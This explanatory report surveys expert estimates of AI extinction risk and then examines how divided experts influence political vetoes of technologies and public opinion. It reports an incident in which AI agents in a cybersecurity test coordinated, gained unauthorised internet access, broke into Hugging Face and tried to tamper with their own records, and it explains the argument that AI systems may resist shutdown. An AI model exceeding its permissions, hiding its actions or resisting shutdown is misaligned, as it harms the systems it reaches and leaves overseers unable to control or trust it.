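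Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said approximately 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams might give a much lower figure if governments acted, so his estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Hubinger's.

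People with extreme views are also more likely to publish them, so a survey of a whole research population gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers think. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys, which began in 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey of AI researchers. The organisers wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The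 mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

Other surveys used smaller or more specialised groups. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a question about human extinction, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning.

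| Who answered | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,489 published AI researchers, December 2024 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than 40% gave at least 10% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Chance of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050 | Three gave 60–80%, others called the risk low, and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it |
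| 272 AI risk specialists, late 2025 | For each of 24 risks, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The Delphi figures are the easiest to misread. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, so readers can infer little about the risk of human extinction from a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers also warned against adding the 24 probabilities together, because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

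In the AI Impacts survey, nearly half of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes below 10%, while a quarter put it at 25% or more. Individual researchers are often uncertain too. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so not all of them can be counted as thinking AI is safe.

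These results aren't directly comparable with Pew's 88%. Pew's question allowed a scientist who saw a tiny chance of harm to answer that GM food was generally safe, whereas AI Impacts asked for the size of the chance. If Pew had asked AAAS members for the probability that GM food causes serious illness, their answers would have varied too, but would probably have clustered near zero, unlike the AI answers.

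### Does training in forecasting narrow the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the median among AI specialists. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about one-eighth as high.

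Participants in the tournament spent months exchanging arguments, and some could win money for persuading others, but the AI specialists and the superforecasters barely converged. This makes it less likely that a simple misunderstanding divided them, but it does not show which group was right. The specialists knew more about AI, but they may have chosen to study its dangers because they already feared them. Superforecasters have a proven record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that record may be of little help in predicting an event that has never happened.

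Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more measurable forecasts, which the institute collected from experts, superforecasters and the public in spring 2026. One question was when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question, although superforecasters surveyed in 2022 had been far less worried than experts about extinction, so expecting rapid progress is evidently a separate judgement from expecting disaster.

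### Why one survey finds 3% and another 10%

A survey by researchers at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict AI Impacts. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% mentioned the alignment and control of AI, meaning making AI systems reliably do what people want. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

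The 97% of AI researchers who did not name extinction as their main worry do not necessarily dismiss the danger, because they were asked what worried them most, not how likely extinction was. A parent whose main worry about their child's journey to school is traffic may still think abduction is possible. Similarly, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could sensibly name deepfakes, which are already doing harm.

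AI Impacts' respondents rank the dangers in a similar order. Portfolio reports that 83% said the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals. The two surveys' results largely agree on similar questions. Karanam is right that everyday misuse worries researchers more than extinction does, but her data cannot show that they think extinction is unlikely.

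The wording of a question can greatly change the estimates people give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, describes an experiment the institute published in 2023. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others had to give odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Most people have little practice with tiny probabilities, and 5% may feel like a small number on a percentage scale. If AI researchers have the same difficulty, the 10% median could be far higher than the risk they actually believe in.

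The same problem affects forecasts of when AI will match humans. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the equivalent date was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, even though the two events sound nearly the same.

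Some scientists also object to the people and assumptions behind the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics also declined, the results would overstate how worried the profession is.

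AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitations did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. More importantly, the organisers looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to be activists, and their median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so it is hard to attribute the overall median to worried people choosing to take part. However, people who have barely considered the question might still write down 5% because it sounds suitably cautious.

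Other samples also have problems. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at only 4%. The experts in the Delphi study specialised in assessing AI risk, so they were probably more worried than AI researchers as a whole.

No plausible correction for these problems would make the results show expert agreement, either that AI is safe or that catastrophe is likely.

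### What AI researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree about more than the probability of extinction. Two of them may give the same estimate but agree on little else, or give very different estimates while disagreeing on only one point.

Experts also disagree about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert put the date at 2050, assuming it comes this century. But 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said AGI already exists, and 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because Cybernews only required AGI to match a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks. Still, someone who expects such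 systems in two years has reason to want rules now, while someone who expects them in 2050 can reasonably wait for better evidence.

Researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI, two-thirds of them academics. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

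The argument behind the second view, called instrumental convergence, is that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. It could resist people without hating them or fearing death. Someone who thinks AI systems will never have goals in this sense has no reason to accept the conclusion, however capable the systems become.

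Respondents' views overlapped more than the two clusters suggest. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Views differed most by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks were overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

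Field also found that many respondents did not know the arguments they were rejecting, and that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15% believed that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

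That seems too strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field also had respondents read one of several short passages, some of which argued for AI risk, and their opinions barely changed. This result gives little support to the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument, though reading a short passage is not the same as knowing the literature.

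Many researchers who take catastrophe seriously do not expect AI systems to rebel. In the Cybernews survey, more of them feared what people would do with AI than what AI would do by itself. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and another 28.2% chose structural effects, including the concentration of power in a few companies. A government that wanted to follow expert advice would need different rules for each of these dangers.

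Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Estimates rest on theoretical arguments and personal judgement about events with no precedent. One of Field's respondents dismissed a reading passage because it extrapolated from past trends, which the respondent thought no scientist should do. Others think that waiting for direct evidence of an AI catastrophe would mean waiting until it had happened. GM food scientists can agree that Séralini's groups were too small because they mostly share a standard for a good feeding trial, but AI researchers have no comparable test for a claim about extinction.

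Some parts of the argument are becoming easier to test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration, compressing years of progress into months or less. Better AI systems would do more and faster research, which would produce still better systems. But each further discovery also tends to take more work than the last. The outcome depends on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort:

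- If *r* is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the AI workforce improves, and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same pace.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as it stays there.

Estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels after AI systems had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the need for computing power to test ideas may well slow it. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI models, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce this runaway acceleration. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow this way, but better data from AI companies could settle that question, unlike most arguments about extinction.

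Researchers who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 20% and still oppose slowing down, perhaps because a slowdown in one country could give less careful developers elsewhere the lead.

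### Where agreement has grown

Agreement has grown most clearly about what AI systems can do now, especially in hacking. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents communicated over an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. After that incident, it is hard to argue that AI agents can attack real computer systems only in theory.

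That paper has 22 co-authors, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academics to warn about AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that governments should require companies to report how far this automation has gone. They do not give a joint probability of catastrophe. They also do not represent the whole field, since researchers who reject their premise would hardly have signed the paper.

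The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired with contributions from more than 100 experts, treats the use of AI in cyberattacks as an established fact but reports that experts still differ on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

Agreement about AI hacking has not settled the question of catastrophic risk. A worried researcher can point out that OpenAI's agents ignored the limits set for them, cooperated, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A sceptic can reply that the agents hacked something during a hacking test, which is very different from wanting to escape human control. The two may agree on every detail of the incident and still disagree about what a much more capable system would do.

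Respondents also broadly support more safety research. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more of it, and only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Opinion on the pace of development has changed much less. The share who preferred a much slower pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the present pace. Cybernews asked a different question of a much smaller group, so the two surveys cannot establish a trend, although researchers may have become more cautious.

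## How could expert disagreement lead politicians to block a technology?

Disagreement among experts could make a politician more likely to block a product in four ways. It can raise the politician's estimate of the danger. A politician who already wanted to block the product can cite the disagreement as the reason. The product's opponents gain scientists who will speak for them. And when specialists cannot agree, the decision may pass to politicians, who have to consider voters.

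Several scholars doubt that expert disagreement matters this much. They think people fight over a technology because they want different things, and that the scientific dispute mostly follows from the fight. European governments withheld approval from GM crops that EFSA had cleared, so politicians can block a technology even when experts are not divided, though division might still make a veto more likely.

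### A few high estimates can be enough

In an invented example, an official has to decide whether to approve a product that would bring a benefit of 1 but cause a loss of 100 if it went disastrously wrong. She multiplies that loss by the probability of disaster and adds K, the political harm she would suffer by approving the product, such as lost votes. She approves it if the benefit exceeds the total.

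If all the politician's experts put the probability at 0.001, the expected loss is 0.1, and she would refuse only if the political penalty were above 0.9. The table shows the results when half of them give a higher figure and she averages the estimates.

| Experts' estimates | Average | Expected loss | Political cost (K) at which she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Above 0.9 |
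| Half say 0.001, half say 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.55 | Above 0.45 |
| Half say 0.001, half say 0.05 | 0.0255 | 2.55 | Zero is enough |

With the widest split, she refuses even if no voter cares. Approval would have to bring her a political gain of more than 1.55 to change her mind. (Her refusal counts as a political veto only if the safety body had cleared the product, for instance by a majority vote.)

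Her decision changes because the average estimate is higher, not because the experts disagree. If they split evenly between 0 and 0.002, the average would still be 0.001 and she would decide as before. But when a danger is unlikely, dissenting experts can raise their estimates much further than they can lower them. If half of them cut their estimate from 0.001 to zero, the expected loss falls by only 0.05, whereas it rises by 2.45 if half raise their estimate to 0.05. Estimates in the AI Impacts survey are skewed in the same way, with a mean well above the median.

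Fewer than one in five experts estimating 0.05 would be enough to make her refuse with K at zero, if she weights all experts equally and the rest stay at 0.001. An official who gave outliers less weight would be harder to sway, and there are other ways to combine estimates.

The official may also be wrong to treat the experts' claims as probabilities. In *Science, Politics and Morality*, von Schomberg (1993) argued that in the dispute over releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment, experts from different disciplines were making plausible but incompatible claims, which policymakers misread as probabilities. If an ecologist says that a gene could spread and a geneticist says that this is unlikely to matter, neither has given the official a number to average. She might still conclude that the product is riskier than she thought, but averaging their claims would make her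 conclusion look more exact than it is.

### Cover for officials and spokesmen for opponents

When experts disagree, a minister who wants to ban a product can cite those who call it dangerous. Rushefsky (1982), in *Technical Disputes*, argued that disputes among scientists let policymakers rationalise any course of action, and used the fight over the herbicide 2,4,5-T as his example. He did not think a "science court", a proposed tribunal for settling technical disputes, could solve the problem, because the scientists disagreed about what counts as knowledge.

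Political cover can change an official's decision even if the average estimate of the risk stays the same. Suppose she would lose 1.2 in votes by approving the hypothetical product and 0.5 through criticism from scientists by refusing it. If the experts agree that the risk is 0.001, approving leaves her at −0.3 (a benefit of 1, minus 0.1 for the risk and 1.2 for the lost votes) and refusing leaves her at −0.5, so she approves. If the experts instead split evenly between 0 and 0.002, approving still leaves her at −0.3, but she can defend a refusal by quoting the more worried half. That reduces her loss from refusing to 0.1, so she refuses.

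But if Rushefsky is right, an official who wants to approve a product can use the same disagreement. This seems to have happened at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for the most dangerous American nuclear waste. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water seeped through the rock, because water could corrode the containers and carry the waste away. Sarewitz (2004) recounts in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that for more than a decade studies put the flow at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found traces of Cold War weapons tests in water 300 metres down, which meant the water had got there in less than 50 years. The combined estimates of seven outside experts then put the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

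Uncertainty about the site had grown, but in July 2002 President George W. Bush signed a resolution that let the Department of Energy apply for a licence to build there. Sarewitz attributes this to the Republicans' consolidated power and their sympathy for the nuclear industry. So the political cover that expert disagreement provides should lead to more vetoes only among officials who already had a reason to block.

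Opponents of a technology also benefit when qualified scientists join them, because a toxicologist who calls a maize variety dangerous is harder to dismiss than a campaigner who says the same. Nelkin (1986), in *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie*, described scientific expertise as an essential political resource, and von Schomberg wrote that interest groups look for experts who share their aims. In the invented example, a respected dissenter who alarms voters raises K.

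Nelkin argued in 1975 that experts on opposing sides tend to cancel each other out. This hurts a company whose case rested mainly on the authority of its scientists more than it hurts opponents who can also mobilise farmers and voters. But it can help a company when most experts think its product is harmful, because a few credentialed dissenters may be enough to weaken the majority's warning.

Scientists may also lose credibility as the fight gets nastier. In *Scientific Credibility, Disagreement, and Error Costs in 17 Biotechnology Policy Subsystems*, Montpetit (2011) surveyed people involved in making biotechnology policy and found that harsh political debate reduced scientists' capacity to give credible advice. An opposition group that recruits an eminent biologist might therefore find, after a year of public quarrelling, that few people outside the group believe her.

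### When the decision passes to politicians

Von Schomberg observes that policymakers rarely see a reason to check research that no expert disputes. When experts contradict one another, policymakers have to decide whom to believe, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*. A minister who would otherwise have approved whatever the safety agency recommended may then want to make the decision himself.

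In the example, the decision has moved from someone whose K is close to zero to someone whose K may be large. If voters dislike the product, a veto becomes more likely. If voters want it, or the minister wants the jobs it would bring, he may be more likely to approve it than a safety regulator who dreads being blamed for an accident. This route makes the result depend more on politics, but does not always make it stricter.

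In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that traditional methods fail when either the uncertainty or the stakes are high. In those cases, they say, everyone with a stake in the issue should help judge the quality of the scientific evidence, as an "extended peer community". Giving people this role need not give them the power to stop a product.

Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies can keep control of their technologies, favoured coordination between interest groups that share power and each hold a veto. He thought this would steer societies away from large, inflexible projects that are hard to undo if they turn out to be mistakes. But the vetoes would also stop more products. If five groups each had a 90% chance of accepting a product, and decided independently,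 all five would accept it only 59% of the time.

### Did the conflict come before the disagreement?

In all four routes, politicians react to disagreement among experts, but the order may be the reverse. In *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), Collingridge and Colin Reeve argued that scientific advice gets too little scrutiny when it fits existing policy (the under-critical model) and too much when people contest the policy (the over-critical model).

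When advice suits everybody, there is little reason to look for its flaws, so experts may appear to agree because few of them have checked. Genus and Stirling mention a prominent expert on lead in the 1930s whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When the policy is contested, each side pays experts to attack the other side's studies. Almost any study has weaknesses, so the technical argument can last as long as the political one.

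If this is right, expert disagreement results from a political fight, and the product might have faced a veto even if the experts had agreed. Collingridge even doubted that technical disputes differ from other disputes. In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, he compared an argument between workers and managers over whether a chemical is poisonous with a dispute over farm subsidies, and asked what the difference was.

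Sarewitz agrees that political conflict produces scientific uncertainty, but he does not think anyone has to distort the science for this to happen. Nature is so complicated that researchers produce far more sound facts than anyone can combine into one picture. Each side can then pick true facts that support what it already wants. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research gives both sides more facts to choose from, so it may prolong the argument.

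He also thinks scientists' disciplines affect which risks they notice. In 2001 the ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist reported that engineered genes had spread into native maize in Mexico, where the government had banned GM maize. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, attacked their laboratory methods and thought the paper worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between crops and wild plants, agreed that half of it was weak but found the other half well supported. Parrott was judging the work by the standards of genetic engineering, while Snow was more interested in what it implied for the plants in the fields.

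Edelmann (2017) found something similar among scientists who took public positions on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Specialists in immunology and virology, the fields closest to the experiments, tended to support the research. Opponents came from a wider mix of disciplines, and specialising in a field such as public health predicted opposition less well than specialising in immunology or virology predicted support. The result fits Sarewitz's theory, although virologists might also support the work because they know its safety precautions better, or because they depend on it.

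Sarewitz's theory fits the dispute over growing GM crops better than the dispute over eating them. Ecologists and geneticists may assess a field of GM maize differently, but years of political conflict have not split scientists evenly over whether approved GM foods are safe to eat.

He also argues that experts express less certainty as the political stakes rise. In 1985 American seismologists gave a 95% probability that an earthquake would strike thinly populated Parkfield, California, by 1993, but none did. Sarewitz suspects that they would have been more cautious about San Francisco, because more people would have checked their work and a false alarm would have done more harm, though this is a guess about a hypothetical case. Shackley and Wynne, whom he cites, suggested the opposite, that scientists admit uncertainty more freely when their work has little bearing on policy.

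The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that the effect of scientific advice depends on whether people share values. In his thought experiment, as American Scientist describes it, readers imagine being in an auditorium with 50 other people. If a tornado may be coming, everyone wants to survive, so they need to know where it is and will probably act together once they do. If they are arguing about abortion, no such fact will settle the matter. Pielke concludes in *The Honest Broker* (2007) that science plays a different role when people share values and face little uncertainty than when they do not. When they do not, he expects that reducing the uncertainty may not produce agreement.

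European attitudes to GM food look more like Sarewitz's abortion case. He cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they would not buy GM food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. They worried about the motives of multinational companies, secretive decisions and the future of European farming. But World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade in GM food only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment, so governments had a reason to present these worries as doubts about safety. Officials in that position would need to cite dissenting scientists, whether or not those scientists had persuaded them.

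Montpetit's survey gives another reason to doubt that expert disagreement explains vetoes. Across the 17 biotechnology policy fields he studied, scientists disagreed with one another even more than other participants did. The survey did not measure vetoes, and some scientists may have disagreed about policy more than about the size of a risk. But if scientists usually disagree when biotechnology reaches politicians, disagreement alone cannot explain why some products are approved and others are not. In a later book on biotechnology policy in North America and Europe, Montpetit argued that policymaking can work well despite such disagreements.

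### When the vote settles nothing

Divided experts can also stop a product without persuading most officials that it is dangerous. In another invented example, a committee has 27 members with one vote each, and any decision needs 15 votes. At first the experts agree that a product is safe, and 17 members want it on the market, 6 want it kept off and 4 abstain. After some of the experts change their minds, three of the product's supporters join the opponents and one abstains. That leaves 13 for, 9 against and 5 abstaining, so the supporters no longer have the 15 votes they need.

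Under an approval gate, the committee votes on whether to permit the product. Its supporters have 13 votes and need 15, so the product stays off the market. Without a gate, the committee votes on whether to ban it. The opponents have only nine votes, so the product stays on sale. The members have the same opinions in both cases, but the results are opposite because the default outcome changes.

If the product had needed approval, losing three supporters would have been enough to block it. If it had not, the original six opponents would have needed nine more votes to ban it. Had the experts at first agreed that the product was dangerous, 17 members might have voted for a ban. A few reassuring scientists could then have cut that number to 13, two short of the 15 needed, and kept the product on sale. Expert disagreement therefore favours blocking a product that needs approval and allowing one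 that does not.

Interested parties have a reason to manufacture disagreement among experts. Opponents of a product that needs approval gain if officials doubt that it is safe, and the maker of a product already on sale gains if officials doubt that it is harmful.

The EU's deadlocked votes on GM crops show that the default can also delay a product when only the governments are divided.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

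A simple count showing more vetoes when experts disagree would fit almost all of these theories. They differ in what else should happen.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement raises the estimated risk | Officials block more often when expert estimates are higher, even if the public ignores the product | Officials ignore the estimates and follow public hostility |
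| Officials use disagreement as cover | Only officials who already had a reason to block react to it | Officials who had favoured the product also turn against it |
| Opponents gain credible spokesmen | Public dissent leads to blocks, but confidential dissent does not | Confidential dissent has the same effect |
| The decision passes to politicians | Ministers decide more cases themselves, and their party predicts the result better | Specialists go on making the decisions |
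| A conflict of values produces both the disagreement and the veto | Campaigns start before the experts divide, and equally contested products face the same odds whatever the experts think | Divisions that arose by chance still lead to blocks |
| The default outcome decides | The same split stops products that need approval and leaves others on sale | Products fare the same under both rules |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A minister might read a worrying report, welcome it as an excuse to block the technology, and then find that the committee is deadlocked anyway. Memoirs and interviews would not help much in separating the minister's motives, because a minister who wanted an excuse would be unlikely to admit it.

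The conflict of values is especially hard to rule out, since a campaign against a product can both frighten officials and prompt scientists to look for its flaws. To rule it out, a researcher would need to study expert disagreement that politics had not caused. For example, an approval body might assign applications to its advisers by lottery, so that some products got a panel with one unusually sceptical member. If officials blocked those products more often than similar ones with a like-minded panel, public hostility could not explain the difference. The researcher would have to exclude any product that the panel as a whole had advised against, since refusing it would not be a political veto.

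## How does the public react to divided experts, and to experts who are overruled?

A minister has more reason to block a product if disagreement among scientists alarms voters. Researchers can test whether it does by giving randomly chosen groups of people different information about what experts think and comparing their answers.

In experiments, mostly on climate change, vaccines and GM food, researchers usually tell people that nearly all experts agree. People readily change their estimate of how many experts agree, but their own beliefs change much less, and their support for policies often does not change at all.

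### How agreement among experts might change minds

Much of this research tests the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and his colleagues set out in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). According to the model, when people raise their estimate of how much scientists agree, they become more likely to believe what the scientists believe, and this increases their support for related policies.

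Suppose a voter assumes only half of food scientists think GM food is safe, then learns that nearly all do. According to the model, she will become a little more confident that it is safe, and so a little less keen on a ban. She is relying on two rules of thumb: experts usually know their subject, and a view most of them share is probably right. The effect should shrink at each step because she also has other reasons for her opinions, such as a dislike of large seed companies.

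*When experts matter* (Lyons, Mérola and colleagues, 2024) tested messages about GM food and vaccines on a national sample of 5,087 people in Spain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Messages about scientific agreement on GM food raised people's estimates of that agreement, made them more likely to think GM organisms safe, and lowered support for a ban, though the researchers describe these effects as relatively modest. The vaccine messages did not change beliefs, perhaps because fewer people were already misinformed about vaccines.

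Vaccine messages have worked better in other studies. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who read that medical scientists agree supported vaccination more than a control group did, by 0.44 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. But the control group had only 43 members, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. *COVID-19 vaccine sceptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging* reports a modest pro-vaccine shift among unvaccinated people.

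The first step of the model has the strongest support. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pooled 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination, and found that a single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement.

### The effect on policy is tiny

Kerr and van der Linden (2021), in *Communicating expert consensus increases personal support for COVID-19 mitigation policies*, tested all the steps on British adults in September 2020. They told one group that 97% of medical scientists agreed that COVID-19 was an international public health emergency, and told another that 60% did. A control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing to prevent tooth decay. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading.

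People who read the 97% message raised their estimate of expert agreement by about eight percentage points. Their belief that COVID-19 was an emergency rose by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Their support for measures such as compulsory masks showed no statistically significant increase over the control group's.

The claim that the message increased policy support depends on a separate calculation. Kerr and van der Linden estimated the strength of each link in standardised units and multiplied them together:

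- from the message to perceived agreement: 0.374
- from perceived agreement to personal belief: 0.139
- from personal belief to policy support: 0.131

The product is about 0.007, so an eight-point rise in perceived agreement went with a 0.008-point rise in policy support on the seven-point scale. The researchers call this small in practical terms.

Even this figure may not show cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but could not randomly assign people's beliefs. Someone who became more worried about COVID-19 while answering the survey might have reported both a stronger belief and more support for the rules, whatever they thought scientists believed.

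In an American experiment, a message about scientists' support for nuclear power raised people's estimates of that support, but its effect on their attitudes was unclear. Researchers told some of about 1,600 people that 65% of scientists supported expanding nuclear power, and told the rest how many Democrats or Republicans did. Estimates of scientists' support rose by about nine points more than estimates of the parties' support. One analysis linked a higher estimate with more favorable attitudes to nuclear power, but another linked it with less favorable ones.

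### Telling people that experts disagree

Researchers have tested whether hearing that only 60% of scientists agree weakens a belief about as much as hearing that 97% agree strengthens it. Kerr and van der Linden did so in Britain, and Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, did so with psychology students in New Zealand. The table gives the average estimates before and after each message.

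| Message | Country | Estimated agreement | Personal belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of medical scientists call COVID-19 an emergency | Britain | 83% to 92% | Slightly stronger |
| 60% of them do | Britain | 80% to 67% | No clear effect |
| 97% of climate scientists say people cause climate change | New Zealand | 79% to 92% | No clear effect |
| 63% of them do | New Zealand | 79% to 67% | No clear effect |
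| 97% of food scientists say GM food is safe | New Zealand | 57% to 87% | Stronger, by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| 63% of them do | New Zealand | 64% to 64% | Not analysed |

The low figures for COVID-19 and climate change made people think scientists were more divided, but did not clearly change their own beliefs. People may not regard 60% agreement as much of a division. When American researchers asked an online sample what share of scientists must agree before there is a consensus, the average answer was about 62%. Kerr and van der Linden, citing Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), suggest that people's sense of agreement may not rise in a straight line with the percentage.

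In 2015 van der Linden and colleagues warned that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can undermine public support. Dolan (2025), in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, reports an experiment more in line with that warning. Brief exposure to misinformation about climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, which tended to lower their belief in human-caused climate change and their support for action. But misinformation also makes claims about the climate itself, so apparent disagreement may not explain the whole effect.

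These experiments tested doubts about a danger, but political vetoes more often involve doubts about safety. A person who fears COVID-19 may stay cautious after hearing that 40% of scientists do not call it an emergency. If she hears that 40% of toxicologists doubt a new food, the same caution gives her a reason to avoid it. Kerr and Wilson's 63% message on GM food could have tested this, but the students already believed that about 64% of food scientists thought it safe, so they learned nothing new.

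Another American experiment used real disputes about GM food. Each participant read one short text. Two of the texts were reassuring, one from the National Academies report and one from an open letter by Nobel laureates. The others presented ENSSER's denial of a consensus and Krimsky and Schwab's complaint about conflicts of interest. A control group read about baseball. Participants thought the reassuring texts more representative of scientists' views, but none of the texts changed how worried they were about GM food or their estimate of how many scientists considered it safe.

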